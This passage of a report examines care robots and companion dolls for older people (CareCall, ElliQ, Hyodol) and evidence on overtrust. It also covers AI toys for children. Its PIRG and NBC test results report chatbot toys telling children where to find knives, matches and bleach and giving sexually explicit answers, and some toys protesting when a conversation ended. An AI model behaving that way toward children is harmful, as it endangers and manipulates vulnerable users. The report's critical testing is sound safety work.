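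The early version did so well partly because it asked only simple questions. When it detected symptoms or its reading of an answer was uncertain, health workers checked the result by reading the transcript or calling back. Lee and colleagues found that older people tended to answer more freely, which made their replies harder to classify. The developers couldn't guarantee that the later, more conversational CareCall would ask about a particular subject, and they had to say so to several local governments that wanted it to check whether people were taking their medicine.

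Unanswered calls are another problem. In Seongnam, 7.3% of calls failed to connect, even though people in quarantine were supposed to answer. The same rate in 1,000 homes would mean about 7,600 failed calls a year. Most would be harmless, but an unanswered call could also mean that someone has collapsed. Automatic redialling would resolve many of them, and a person would have to check the rest.

### New York's 95% reduction in loneliness

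New York has justified its programme mainly by its effect on loneliness. In August 2023, the state's Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" (*NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*, 2023). Greg Olsen, who heads the office, repeated the figure to WAMC the next month.

Other reports give the number a different meaning. That same September, Fortune wrote that Olsen said 95% of users had reported feeling less lonely. By 2024, a report from the office said that 95% of users found the robots "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being", according to *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?*, a New York Times article published in The Star.

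A 95% reduction in loneliness is very different from 95% of users calling a device helpful. The Hyodol owners studied by Jung and colleagues started with an average of 44 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. If their loneliness above the minimum score had fallen by 95%, their average would have been about 21, and hardly anyone would have felt lonely. The average actually fell to 41.3, a reduction of about 11% on the same basis. But 95% of users could truthfully call a device helpful if it made each of them slightly less lonely, or if they just liked it.

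All three versions come from the office's own pilot, and ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) described data from it as unpublished. In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (March 2024), ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, asked what the 95% meant and answered with usage figures, such as more than 30 interactions a day. Those figures show that people didn't unplug the device, but ElliQ starts many of the conversations itself, and frequent use doesn't necessarily mean less loneliness.

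Most likely, 95% was always a share of users and the press release misstated it as a reduction. Even as a share, it is hard to interpret without knowing who answered. In February 2026, *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) still described a 95% reduction, but only among people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. Suppose 100 people receive a device, 30 give up within a month, and 40 of the remaining 70 answer a survey. If 38 of those 40 say it helped, the agency can report 95%, although only 38 of the original 100 said so.

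Asking users whether the robot is helpful could also miss harm. Martha Lipham, an ElliQ owner in Elmira who uses a wheelchair, told WAMC that she loved the device and was sure it loved her too. She had skipped bingo night to talk to it and was less interested in going out. She would presumably be among the 95%. She may well be less lonely, but she is also seeing fewer people. A neighbour who notices her absence from bingo may be a better safeguard than anything ElliQ can send.

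New York could have measured loneliness properly with little extra work. Its enrolment assessment already includes two questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which ask how often people feel that no one really knows them well and how often they feel no longer close to anyone. The office could ask both again after six months. ElliQ can conduct surveys itself, although owners may rate the device more favourably when it asks the questions.

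### Before-and-after results and controlled trials

Unlike New York, Jung and colleagues published before-and-after scores. They followed 278 Hyodol owners in rural and medically underserved areas, whose average age was 81 and nearly all of whom lived alone. After about six months, their average score on a 15-point depression scale had fallen from 6.69 to 5.05, and the number at high risk of depression from 92 to 51. People also reported taking their medicine somewhat more reliably.

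The doll may have caused some of this, but the study had no comparison group to rule out other explanations. The owners began receiving home-care visits at about the same time, and they had video interviews that included counselling. The first survey took place between December and March and the second between July and November, so people may have felt better because the weather was warmer. People who score very badly on a questionnaire also tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever happens in between. Hyodol's maker supported the research, and Jung and colleagues call the results preliminary.

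The owners who chatted most with the doll also improved most. This may be because the doll helped, or because people feel more like chatting as their mood lifts. The 14 owners whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms showed no significant improvement. That group is too small to show that the doll doesn't help such people, but the result gives no reason to rely on the doll for them.

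The fall from 92 to 51 people in the high-risk group is a net change. The odds ratio that Jung and colleagues report implies that about 60 people left the group and about 19 others entered it. A supervisor most needs to find those 19, because they got worse while a doll asked them every day how they felt.

Results like these call for caution. In the Australian trial of PARO, the robotic seal, a switched-off seal affected mood as much as a working one. Without that comparison, researchers might have credited the robotics with the effect. Neither that trial nor the smaller one on loneliness involved people living alone, and neither tested whether anybody responds to an alert.

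A companion robot at home should probably be compared with another way of spending the same money. New York's programme costs about $700,000 a year for roughly 900 devices, or about $780 each. If a paid caller costs $30 an hour, $780 would buy 26 hours a year, enough for a half-hour call every week. ElliQ is available far more often, but a caller can notice that someone sounds confused and act on it. New York has had people on a waiting list, according to Hoodline. The state could offer a device to some of them and a weekly call to others, chosen at random, and compare both groups with those still waiting.

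### How to tell whether remote supervision works

An agency can't tell from satisfaction surveys whether remote supervision works. It would need to know how quickly someone responds, how many emergencies the system misses, and how much staff time each user takes.

Agencies should measure response time from the moment a person needs help to the moment somebody capable of helping reaches them. The time between an alert and a click on a dashboard is easier to measure but leaves out most of the wait. For a Hyodol inactivity alarm, it would leave out at least 24 hours. With the agreement of some owners, agencies could also run drills, triggering test alerts at random times, including nights and weekends, without warning the responders. The slowest tenth of responses would matter more than the average, because a service that usually answers in five minutes is still unsafe if weekend alerts sometimes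 wait until Monday.

An agency could find missed emergencies by comparing its alerts with ambulance calls, hospital admissions and deaths among its users, and by asking users every month about falls that did not send them to hospital. In the illustrative programme, 1,000 homes would have 500 emergencies a year. If the system caught 90% of them, the agency could estimate the detection rate from a year of records to within about three percentage points. With 100 homes the margin would be about eight points, so small programmes would need to pool their records.

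Slower declines need a similar check. Jung and colleagues have depression scores and the dolls' records of daily answers for many owners. They could find out whether the answers of the roughly 19 people who became high-risk had worsened, how many other owners' answers looked equally bad, and whether a welfare worker got in touch. That would test supervision much better than the average change in mood does.

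Staff hours per user should include the time of everyone who sets up or repairs devices, reads reports, follows up false alarms, or passes on requests for lunches and lifts to the doctor. In Seoul, the monitoring workers spent about 39 hours per user per year at the pilot's rate, not counting the time of the officials who received their reports. A programme with fewer staff hours isn't necessarily more efficient, since the easiest way to reduce the hours is to stop reading the reports. Agencies should publish hours alongside response times and missed emergencies. If the drills show that nobody answers between Friday evening and Monday morning, families need to know that before they decide how often to visit.

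## Whether people trust care robots more than they should

People use the word "overtrust" for believing what a robot says, obeying it, and depending on it emotionally, but a person can do one of these without the others. For example, someone may obey a robot only because refusing feels rude, and someone who ignores a companion robot's reminders may still be unable to sleep without it.

Most of the experiments measure obedience among students and other healthy adults. Most of the evidence about frail older people concerns emotional dependence.

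### Obeying a robot that has just failed

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues published the best-known test of obedience to robots, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. On the way, it took some of them into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the marked door they had used to come in.

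In the main experiment of Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), all 26 people followed the robot, although half had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected that half to ignore it. Thirteen people is a small group, but since all of them followed the robot, probably at least 80% of people would do so in the same conditions. In a follow-up, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told volunteers that it had broken down, yet people still followed its directions in the smoke. Only obvious mistakes during the emergency itself discouraged people from following it, and some still went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

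The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations from the researchers that have little to do with trust. The volunteers may have guessed that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Most were college students, who may be unusually comfortable with technology. The group has also simulated evacuations on a computer. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to let a robot guide them. Georgia Tech reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Smoke and an alarm may therefore stop people from using what they have just learned about a robot.

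*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes a test without any emergency, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Forty people aged 19 to 60 each came to have lunch with a friend, found that the friend was not home, and met the friend's robot instead. The robot worked properly for some of them, but for others it carried out a different choice from the one they had made and sometimes drove the wrong way. It then asked everyone to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it gave them.

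People who met the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Twenty-seven of the 40 participants poured the juice on the plant. The other third did not, so people weren't obeying blindly. When asked why they had complied, 26 people said, in effect, that they were just following instructions, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher, which would mean they were trusting the university more than the robot. Salem and colleagues' main report on the experiment, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, adds that compliance depended on whether the effects of a request could be undone.

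A person can also obey a robot without believing anything it says. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* reports that about half the participants kept doing a tedious task under a robot's direction after they had said they wanted to stop.

### Siding with a robot against someone's memory

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem closer to a care robot's daily work. The researchers showed 176 adults, with an average age of 41, a video shot from the point of view of a robot's owner. The robot says it is four o'clock and time for the owner's medicine, but the owner remembers the time as five. When asked what they would do in the owner's place, 113 people chose the robot's time, 53 chose five o'clock, and ten gave another answer.

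Half the participants saw a robot that only repeated the time. The other half saw one that explained itself and cited its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. Wang and colleagues call this transparency, although the robot disclosed where its schedule came from but not how often it was wrong. Among participants who picked one of the two times, 73% sided with the robot when it gave no explanation and 63% when it did. The difference wasn't statistically significant. But the sample was so small that the explanation's true effect could be anything from a slight increase in agreement with the robot to a drop of about 25 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless.

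The explanation changed whom people blamed. Without it, half thought the owner had misremembered, and 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With it, 22% blamed the owner's memory, and 35% thought someone else had changed the information. Of the participants who blamed the owner's memory, 87% followed the robot, compared with 16 of the 35 who blamed the robot and 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed its information.

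Wang and colleagues see overtrust in those last two groups, and they are probably right about some of it. But a husband who changes the schedule may have just spoken to the doctor, and trusting a robot over one's own memory is often sensible. Suppose the robot's schedule is right 95% of the time and the owner's memory 80%. When the two disagree and one of them is right, it will be the robot in about 83% of cases. If children playing with the iPad have changed the schedule so that it is right only 70% of the time, the robot will be right in only about 37% of those disagreements, and the owner should go with her memory. Participants couldn't tell from the video which of these situations they were in. The best answer in both is to read the label on the packet, but that wasn't one of the listed choices.

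The participants were also judging the memory of a fictional stranger. People may defend their own memory more stubbornly, or less stubbornly if they know they have dementia.

### Strangers, staff and relatives

People obey robots much less readily outside a laboratory. Serena Booth had a robot ask people at a Harvard student residence to let it into the building. Robohub reports that people on their own did so in 19% of trials, compared with 71% for groups. People on their own were more willing to let it out, which they did 40% of the time. Only one of the 108 participants stopped to ask the robot about card access. Since groups let the robot in more often than individuals did, having other people around doesn't guarantee that somebody will object.

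Care workers can overtrust a robot without obeying it or even thinking about it. Mitsubishi's handbook of near misses includes "do not over-trust" among its ten rules for using care robots safely. In one example, a monitoring device had no power, and staff didn't know what the resident was doing. Their routine was to respond to alerts, and it didn't include checking that the device was on. By following that routine, they treated silence as a sign that all was well, whether or not they had a high opinion of the device.

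Examples like this establish that staff overtrust happens in ordinary care, but not how often.

New kinds of robot may give staff more opportunities to trust a robot too much. In the nursing-home study by Zhong and Schmiedel, care staff and therapists wanted the planned escort robot to report on a resident's condition at each handover. One therapist called trust "the prerequisite" for working with it. If those reports replace a short conversation between the carer and the therapist, the therapist may not hear that the resident slept badly and seems confused, and is then less likely to notice when a report is wrong.

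Relatives have the least opportunity to find out that a device has failed, and researchers have studied them least. The handbook gives the hypothetical example of a visiting care worker who switches off a sensor in someone's home and forgets to switch it back on. A daughter who lives far away would have no way of seeing this. Relatives can also cause errors. Wang and colleagues point out that several people in a household may be able to change a robot's settings, and that the person who takes the medicine may not know about the change.

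Experience corrects this to some extent. According to *Wearing Trust* (2026), older people who wear health monitors adjust their trust as they use them, mainly by checking the readings against how they feel. They develop rules about when to believe the device without learning how it works or when it is likely to fail. Checking against how they feel is a reasonable way to notice a wrong sleep score, but it works poorly for a condition that causes no symptoms until late, because a wrong reading that matches how someone feels will make both the reading and the feeling seem more reliable.

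### Comfort and dependence among Hyodol owners

For *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026) interviewed older people in South Korea who live alone with a Hyodol doll. The owners described warmth, conversation and more independence. But the researchers found excessive dependence, frustration and anxiety about "mutual care" too, since owners also look after the doll. Such interviews can show that comfort and anxiety coexist, but not how common either is among the thousands of Hyodol owners.

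*AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim, 2026) reanalysed another researcher's interviews with seven doll owners aged 69 to 80. All lived alone and had owned the doll for five to ten months. One put a woollen hat on it before going out in the cold. Another felt that it wanted to come along when she left it at home. A 74-year-old woman said she felt "empty and fearful" when her doll went away for repair, partly because she would have to face any crisis alone.

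Her fear had a practical basis, because an owner can contact a relative by pressing the doll's hand. A 77-year-old woman did this one night when she was vomiting and so dizzy that she thought she would die, and her daughter rushed over. She now sleeps with the doll beside her. Her trust in the hand button is well founded, since it worked in a real emergency. It would become overtrust if she assumed that the doll would also call her daughter when she couldn't reach its hand. The inactivity alarm takes at least 24 hours, which she couldn't have learned from what happened that night.

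Critics of companion robots worry particularly about what happens when the robot is taken away. In *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues (2023) placed humanoid robots with 13 older people who had some cognitive decline and lived alone, then took the robots away after one to four months. The participants were distressed and lonely without the robots, but they also said that the relationship had been meaningful and that they were content with their memories of it. With so few people and no comparison group, this pilot can't show whether they ended up better or worse off than if they had never had a robot, but the loss doesn't seem to have been devastating.

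Agencies may also be able to spot attachment early. Yamazaki and colleagues describe a study by van Maris and others in which 14 older people met the robot Pepper eight times over four weeks. On average their attachment didn't grow, but two people became highly attached and remained so, and van Maris thought they might trust the robot too much. An agency that asked new owners about attachment in the first few weeks could give such people more attention.

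It is less clear that emotional attachment makes people believe or obey a robot. Jung and Kim suggest that closeness to the doll may leave owners unusually open to its prompts, but they didn't test this. In the medicine experiment by Wang and colleagues, some participants saw a robot that greeted its owner, recalled earlier conversations and showed empathy, while others saw a curt one. Among those who picked one of the two times, 74% of the first group sided with the robot, compared with 62% of the second. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, and watching a robot on video for two minutes is unlikely to create attachment.

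### People who distrust robots or give them up

Much of the evidence suggests that people don't trust care robots too much. Care homes often stop using their robots within months, and many Hyodol owners touch the doll much less after three weeks. Two of the seven owners in the reanalysed interviews, both men, disliked the doll at first. One called it "parrot-like" and the other found it childish and irritating, though both later warmed to it.

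*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, a paper published in October 2026, predicts that older people will ignore a friendly but unreliable robot. People in the Hertfordshire experiment did what a faulty robot asked, which seems to contradict this prediction, but they met the robot only once, at someone else's invitation, and knew they would be leaving soon. An owner has to live with the robot's mistakes and can put it away.

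People can also use a robot without welcoming it. In *Integrating Social Assistive Robots, IoT, Virtual Communities and Smart Objects*, Luperto, Monroy and colleagues (2022) installed a system of sensors, activities and smart household objects in the homes of older people living alone, for at least ten weeks each. Half of them also got a 1.7-metre-tall robot. Those with the robot used the system significantly more but found it slightly less acceptable. An agency that took their heavier use as a sign of trust would have misread them.

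People often have good reasons for distrust. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan, 2026) reviews 59 studies in which older people talked about trusting or distrusting technology. One person who used a password manager but kept a backup said, "the fact that I have a back-up says I don't trust it". A carer does much the same when she answers a bed sensor's alerts but still makes rounds. Another participant refused a mobile phone because her daughter would use it to keep checking on her. Better accuracy would not have changed her mind, because she objected to being checked on.

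Risvy and colleagues also found that bad experiences affected trust in a wider range of technology than good ones did. One person came to trust an antivirus brand after using its program for years, while another became wary of her smartphone after her Facebook account was hacked. A man with cognitive impairment gave up mobile phones for a while after one with satellite positioning failed on a walk. He began to trust them again only after his partner introduced a new phone and it proved reliable. The review covers mostly phones, computers and smart-home devices, and its search terms selected studies that mention trust, so it can't be used to estimate how common distrust of care robots is. But it shows that a single failure can lead someone to stop using a technology rather than adjust their trust to match its reliability.

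One family member can therefore overtrust a device while another undertrusts it. Suppose the woman who didn't want her daughter checking on her accepts a tracking phone to avoid an argument, but leaves it in a drawer. Her daughter looks at the map each evening, sees the phone at home, assumes her mother is safe there, and doesn't call.

### Testing the remedies

Designers have usually tried to make people trust robots more. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for calibrating trust instead, which sometimes means lowering it. Penn State's *CAREER* project aims to build evacuation robots that actively prevent overtrust. Several remedies have been proposed, but there is little evidence for most of them.

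One approach is for the robot to show how sure it is. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends that a robot show what it detected and why it responded, and pass the decision to a person when its confidence is low, for instance about a possible fall. This should help with blurred images and mumbled commands, but not when the robot is wrong and its confidence is high. If a child has changed the medicine schedule, the robot will still show high confidence in the new time, and a sensor without power can't display a warning. Users also need to understand what they see. In another example from Mitsubishi's handbook, the user of a powered mobility aid saw its low-battery warning, didn't know what it meant, and kept using the aid until the power ran out.

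Admitting mistakes has worked less well. In the smoke experiment, people followed a robot just after an experimenter told them it was broken. In the Hertfordshire house, visible faults lowered people's opinion of the robot but didn't make them less likely to do what it asked. Only errors during the emergency made a difference, so a warning probably has to come with the doubtful instruction, as in "I may have the wrong time, so please check the packet". A general apology could even increase people's trust by making the robot more likeable. Robohub has reported that people prefer expressive, communicative robots to more efficient ones.

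Makers of plain robots hope that people will expect less of them. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* did not find that a robot's form affected obedience, which agrees with what Momotaz Begum's team concluded about looks in its New Hampshire trial. How people introduce the robot may matter more. In a University of Toronto experiment with 32 people, which Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes, a Pepper robot either ran the session or assisted a human experimenter. People trusted its help more when it was the assistant. If a care home calls its robot "just an assistant" so that residents won't be in awe of it, the residents may follow it more readily.

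*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes structured first sessions in which new owners run into the robot's limits before they use it alone. There is a good case for this, because people learn slowly about errors from ordinary use. If a robot gives two reminders a day and gets one in 200 wrong, about three-quarters of owners will see no mistake in the first month. By the time they see one, they will have lost the habit of checking. However, the people in the smoke experiment had in effect just had such a session, and they still followed the robot. A person with dementia may also forget the session by the following week, so it would probably do more good for a daughter or a new care worker.

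The most promising remedies work whether people trust a device too much or too little. Mitsubishi advises care homes to check that monitoring devices are on at the start of every shift and after anything unusual has happened in the room. It also suggests that homes keep up their usual rounds after installing sensors until staff can use them well. Nobody seems to have tested these rules in a trial, and they take staff time. A private home has no shifts, so a relative would have to make a habit of testing the device, perhaps by asking her mother to press the doll's hand during their Sunday call.

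### Measuring overtrust in real homes

Questionnaires are a weak guide to whether people trust a robot too much. At Hertfordshire, people's ratings of the robot fell while their compliance stayed much the same. In the medicine experiment, those who followed the robot rated its performance only slightly higher than those who went with the owner's memory (4.7 against 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 7), and the difference wasn't significant. Researchers would learn more by recording what people do when a robot is right and when it is wrong. The invented figures below show why both cases are necessary.

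| Owner | Correct reminders followed | Wrong reminders followed | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | Overtrust |
| B | 95% | 20% | Calibrated trust |
| C | 15% | 10% | Undertrust |

The difference between owners A and B shows only when the robot makes a mistake. A satisfaction survey, or a count of the reminders they follow, would give both the same high score.

Real mistakes are too rare and too dangerous to wait for, so researchers would have to plant harmless ones. With owners' agreement, a companion robot could give the wrong day for the rubbish collection or announce a television programme an hour early. Owners would know that this might happen at some point during the year, but not when. That would make some of them more suspicious, so the study would tend to underestimate overtrust. With 300 owners and one planted mistake each, it could measure, to within about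 six percentage points, what share of owners believed the robot. People may be more careful about pills than about rubbish, so researchers should ask them separately what they do when a medicine reminder looks wrong.

The timing of the mistakes matters as much as their number. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* points out that single-session studies can't detect overtrust that builds up over many uneventful uses. To find out whether it does, researchers could plant a mistake in the first month for a randomly chosen half of the owners and in the tenth month for the rest. The owners should be the sort of people who receive care robots, since the participants in the Hertfordshire experiment were all 60 or younger and those in Toronto were all 41 or younger.

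A similar test for care staff would be to disconnect a bed sensor while a researcher watches the resident, and time how long staff take to notice. In a home that checks its devices at every shift change, they should notice within one shift. For relatives, an agency could randomly assign the alert app to half of the families who want it, and compare how often the two groups phone and visit over the following year. Fewer visits wouldn't prove overtrust if the device detected the emergencies that relatives used to discover when visiting, so the agency would need to compare the drop in visits with the number of falls and illnesses that the device missed.

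## Robots and AI toys for children

Hardly anyone has studied robots that mind children while the parents are elsewhere, so the evidence comes from similar products, such as classroom robots, companion robots that families buy for a child and, mainly, AI toys. An AI toy is usually a doll, stuffed animal or small robot with a microphone and a speaker, connected over the internet to a commercial chatbot. Makers sell these toys as companions or teaching aids, but a four-year-old alone with one is in much the same position as a child with a robot nanny.

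Research on AI toys is new. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) note in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* that most of it deals with adults' opinions, policy or technical risks, and little of it with how children use the toys. Most of what is known about AI toys comes from products that went wrong.

### A banned doll, a closed company and a location tracker

My Friend Cayla was a doll that answered children's questions. It had a concealed microphone and connected by Bluetooth to a phone or tablet app, which linked it to the internet. Genesis Toys made the doll and Vivid distributed it in Europe, according to IBTimes UK's *Germany tells parents to destroy talking dolls My Friend Cayla*. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council reported that Cayla and another toy, i-Que, failed basic standards of consumer rights, security and privacy, according to BEUC's *German regulator bans spying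 doll Cayla* (2017). A law student at Saarland University argued that the doll was an illegal transmitter under German law because people could use it to eavesdrop (Spirit Legal, *Cayla as an illegal eavesdropping device?*).

Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), took the same view and banned the doll that February. It asked parents to destroy the microphone, though Fortune (2017) reported that those who kept the doll would face no penalty. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, complained that buyers would struggle to get compensation. A parent sitting beside the doll would have noticed nothing wrong, but the regulator didn't have to find a child who had been spied on, because the law covers what a device can do.

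Scripts limited what talking toys of that period could say, so people worried mainly about who was listening. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, chose its replies from thousands of lines prepared by writers, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy-safety report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Mattel later withdrew the doll after criticism over hacking and privacy.

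In 2020, the American company Embodied launched Moxie, a small blue robot with an expressive face, designed with autistic children in mind. It led children through activities on themes such as empathy and friendship, and it relied on the company's servers. It cost $799, according to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*. Mozilla Foundation's privacy review, *Moxie Robot*, warned that the robot had to record what a child said and share it with companies such as Google and OpenAI.

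In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had failed. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* reported that most buyers would get no refund. The company promised parents a guide to breaking the news to their children (Jacobs, 2024, *Sorry, kid, your robot friend is about to die*). Embodied's chief executive said in Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* that some parents offered to pay subscription fees "far above" anything the company had considered, and that others suggested buying it.

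Embodied then released software that lets a family run the robot from its own home. The company's message to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, said that it was critical to install the latest update and that the servers would close by 30 January. The software kept the robot working for parents who could follow the instructions, but they now have to run it themselves, with no company to correct what it says. Nobody seems to have followed up with the Moxie children to learn how they took the loss. The older people who lost their robots in the pilot by Yamazaki and colleagues were distressed but valued their memories, and a six-year-old may react quite differently.

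In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Apitor, which makes programmable robot toys. Its Android app included a software kit from a company based in China, which let that company collect children's locations. The FTC alleged that Apitor neither told parents nor got their consent, although its privacy policy said it complied with the American rule requiring both. Even parents who read the policy carefully would have been misled. Apitor agreed to delete the data unless parents approved, and to get consent in future. The BayNet's *Apitor Robot Toys Tracking Location Data Without Consent* reports that the settlement also included a $500,000 penalty, which was suspended.

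### Toys that run on adult chatbots

Toys that run on chatbots aren't limited to scripted lines. In 2025 Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth wouldn't stay online. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. When a researcher asked where to find knives, the bear suggested a kitchen drawer or a block on the countertop and added that a child should ask an adult for help. With a different model selected, it explained step by step how to light a match. It also discussed sex in detail and brought up ideas the researchers hadn't mentioned. Combs (2025) reports that these conversations lasted more than ten minutes.

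OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, Kumma, and carried out a safety audit. By the following month Kumma was on sale again and no longer gave those answers, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

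OpenAI didn't let children under 13 use its models directly, but toy companies could build products for three-year-olds on them. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that its rules require these companies to keep minors safe, that it gives them tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitors for violations. The researchers couldn't establish whether toy companies had to use the tools. When PIRG looked into this again in March 2026, its researchers built a teddy-bear chatbot in 15 minutes and found that major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

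In January 2026 two security researchers found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to a web console belonging to Bondu, a maker of AI stuffed animals, and read more than 50,000 chats between children and their toys. The console also showed names, birth dates and family details, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. Bondu quickly closed the console and said it had found no sign that anyone except the researchers had accessed it. The company had advertised 18 months of work on the toy's safety and behaviour, but Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) notes that Bondu's safety claims didn't mention security or privacy.

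PIRG tested seven toys for its next annual report, in November 2026. The table combines PIRG's results from both years, as reported by Murray and colleagues, Daily Voice (*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026) and Giella (*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, 2026).

| Toy | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma bear (FoloToy) | Said where to find knives, pills and matches; discussed sex at length | Cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones |
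| Miko 3 robot | Said where to find matches and plastic bags with the child's age set to 5 | Less likely to protest when a conversation ended; owners could turn the chatbot off |
| Curio Grok rocket | Refused most questions about dangerous objects | Listened whenever it was on |
| Alilo bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers | Did so again; also said where to find bleach, batteries and knives |
| GoLabs panda | Not tested | Listed ten places to find knives; gave sexually explicit answers |
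| Ropet robotic pet | Not tested | Took photos with its child-protection mode on |

Pressure from testers worked on FoloToy but much less well on Alilo, which had said in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". In the same month as PIRG's second round, NBC News found that a plush cat, the Contixo Pixie-Paw, would describe massacres and sexual violence, although its maker advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the toy from their websites, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026).

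Amazon was still selling the cat at that point. On 23 November more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. By early December Amazon had removed most of them. It removed toys from Miko too, although Miko says PIRG's 2026 report found its guardrails the most consistent. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. If the approval process doesn't distinguish good toys from bad ones, makers will have less reason to improve theirs.

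### What the tests can and can't measure

Almost all these faults are hazards that adults found by looking for them. If a toy tells a researcher where the matches are, that is neither an incident nor a near miss under the definitions used for care robots, because no child was there. None of the published tests describes a child getting hurt by following a toy's advice.

A frightening answer also matters less if only a determined adult could get it. Murray and colleagues mention that a journalist's friend got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach and guns, but they doubt that young children would push as hard. But a five-year-old might easily ask, "Where can I find knives in the house?"

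Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, found in January 2026 that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children (reported in Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). Testers ask about drugs and dangerous objects on purpose, whereas most children probably talk more about things like dinosaurs, so the figure doesn't measure how much of what a child hears is unsuitable. It is useful for comparing toys that were asked the same questions.

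### Whether children believe a robot

The best experiment on how children respond to a robot's mistakes is in *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018). It adapts a test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say aloud which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The answer is obvious, but the participant hears the rest of the group answer first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all give the same wrong answer.

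Sixty adults took part. Twenty did the test alone, 20 with three people working for the researchers, and 20 with three small humanoid robots. Adults made significantly more mistakes when the people gave wrong answers, and 83% of their mistakes matched the group's answer. The robots had no measurable effect on them.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. When the robots were wrong, the children tested with them made significantly more mistakes than those tested alone, and 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen at random between the two wrong lines. In the six rounds when the robots were right, the children tested with them did no worse than the others, so distraction alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

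The adults in the line test could see the right answer for themselves, and nobody was rushing them. This may explain why they resisted the robots, while everyone in the smoke experiment followed a robot that pointed to an exit. Some of the children went along with the robots even though they could see the right answer too.

Vollmer and colleagues couldn't tell whether children give in to robots more or less than to other children, because their study had no comparison group with child actors. The children may also have deferred to the adults who had brought the robots. If so, children could defer to a toy at home for the same reason, since it also comes from an adult they trust.

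Three robots that agree exert more pressure than one toy, so the experiment may overstate a toy's influence in a child's bedroom. It may also understate that influence, because it tested only whether children would contradict their own eyes, and a child who asks a toy whether a berry is safe to eat has no answer of her own to defend. In Asch's experiments, people conformed far less when even one member of the group disagreed. A parent or older brother who says "I don't think that's right" might protect a child from a robot's influence in the same way, but only if they are in the room. The robot experiment didn't test this.

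Children have been less docile in recent studies with AI toys. Dangol and colleagues gave three Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11, in two sessions in October 2025. The children treated the toys as social beings and tried to work out whether each was more like a friend or an authority. When the toys misunderstood or stalled, as they often did, the children began to test and provoke them rather than losing interest, and their play became increasingly hostile.

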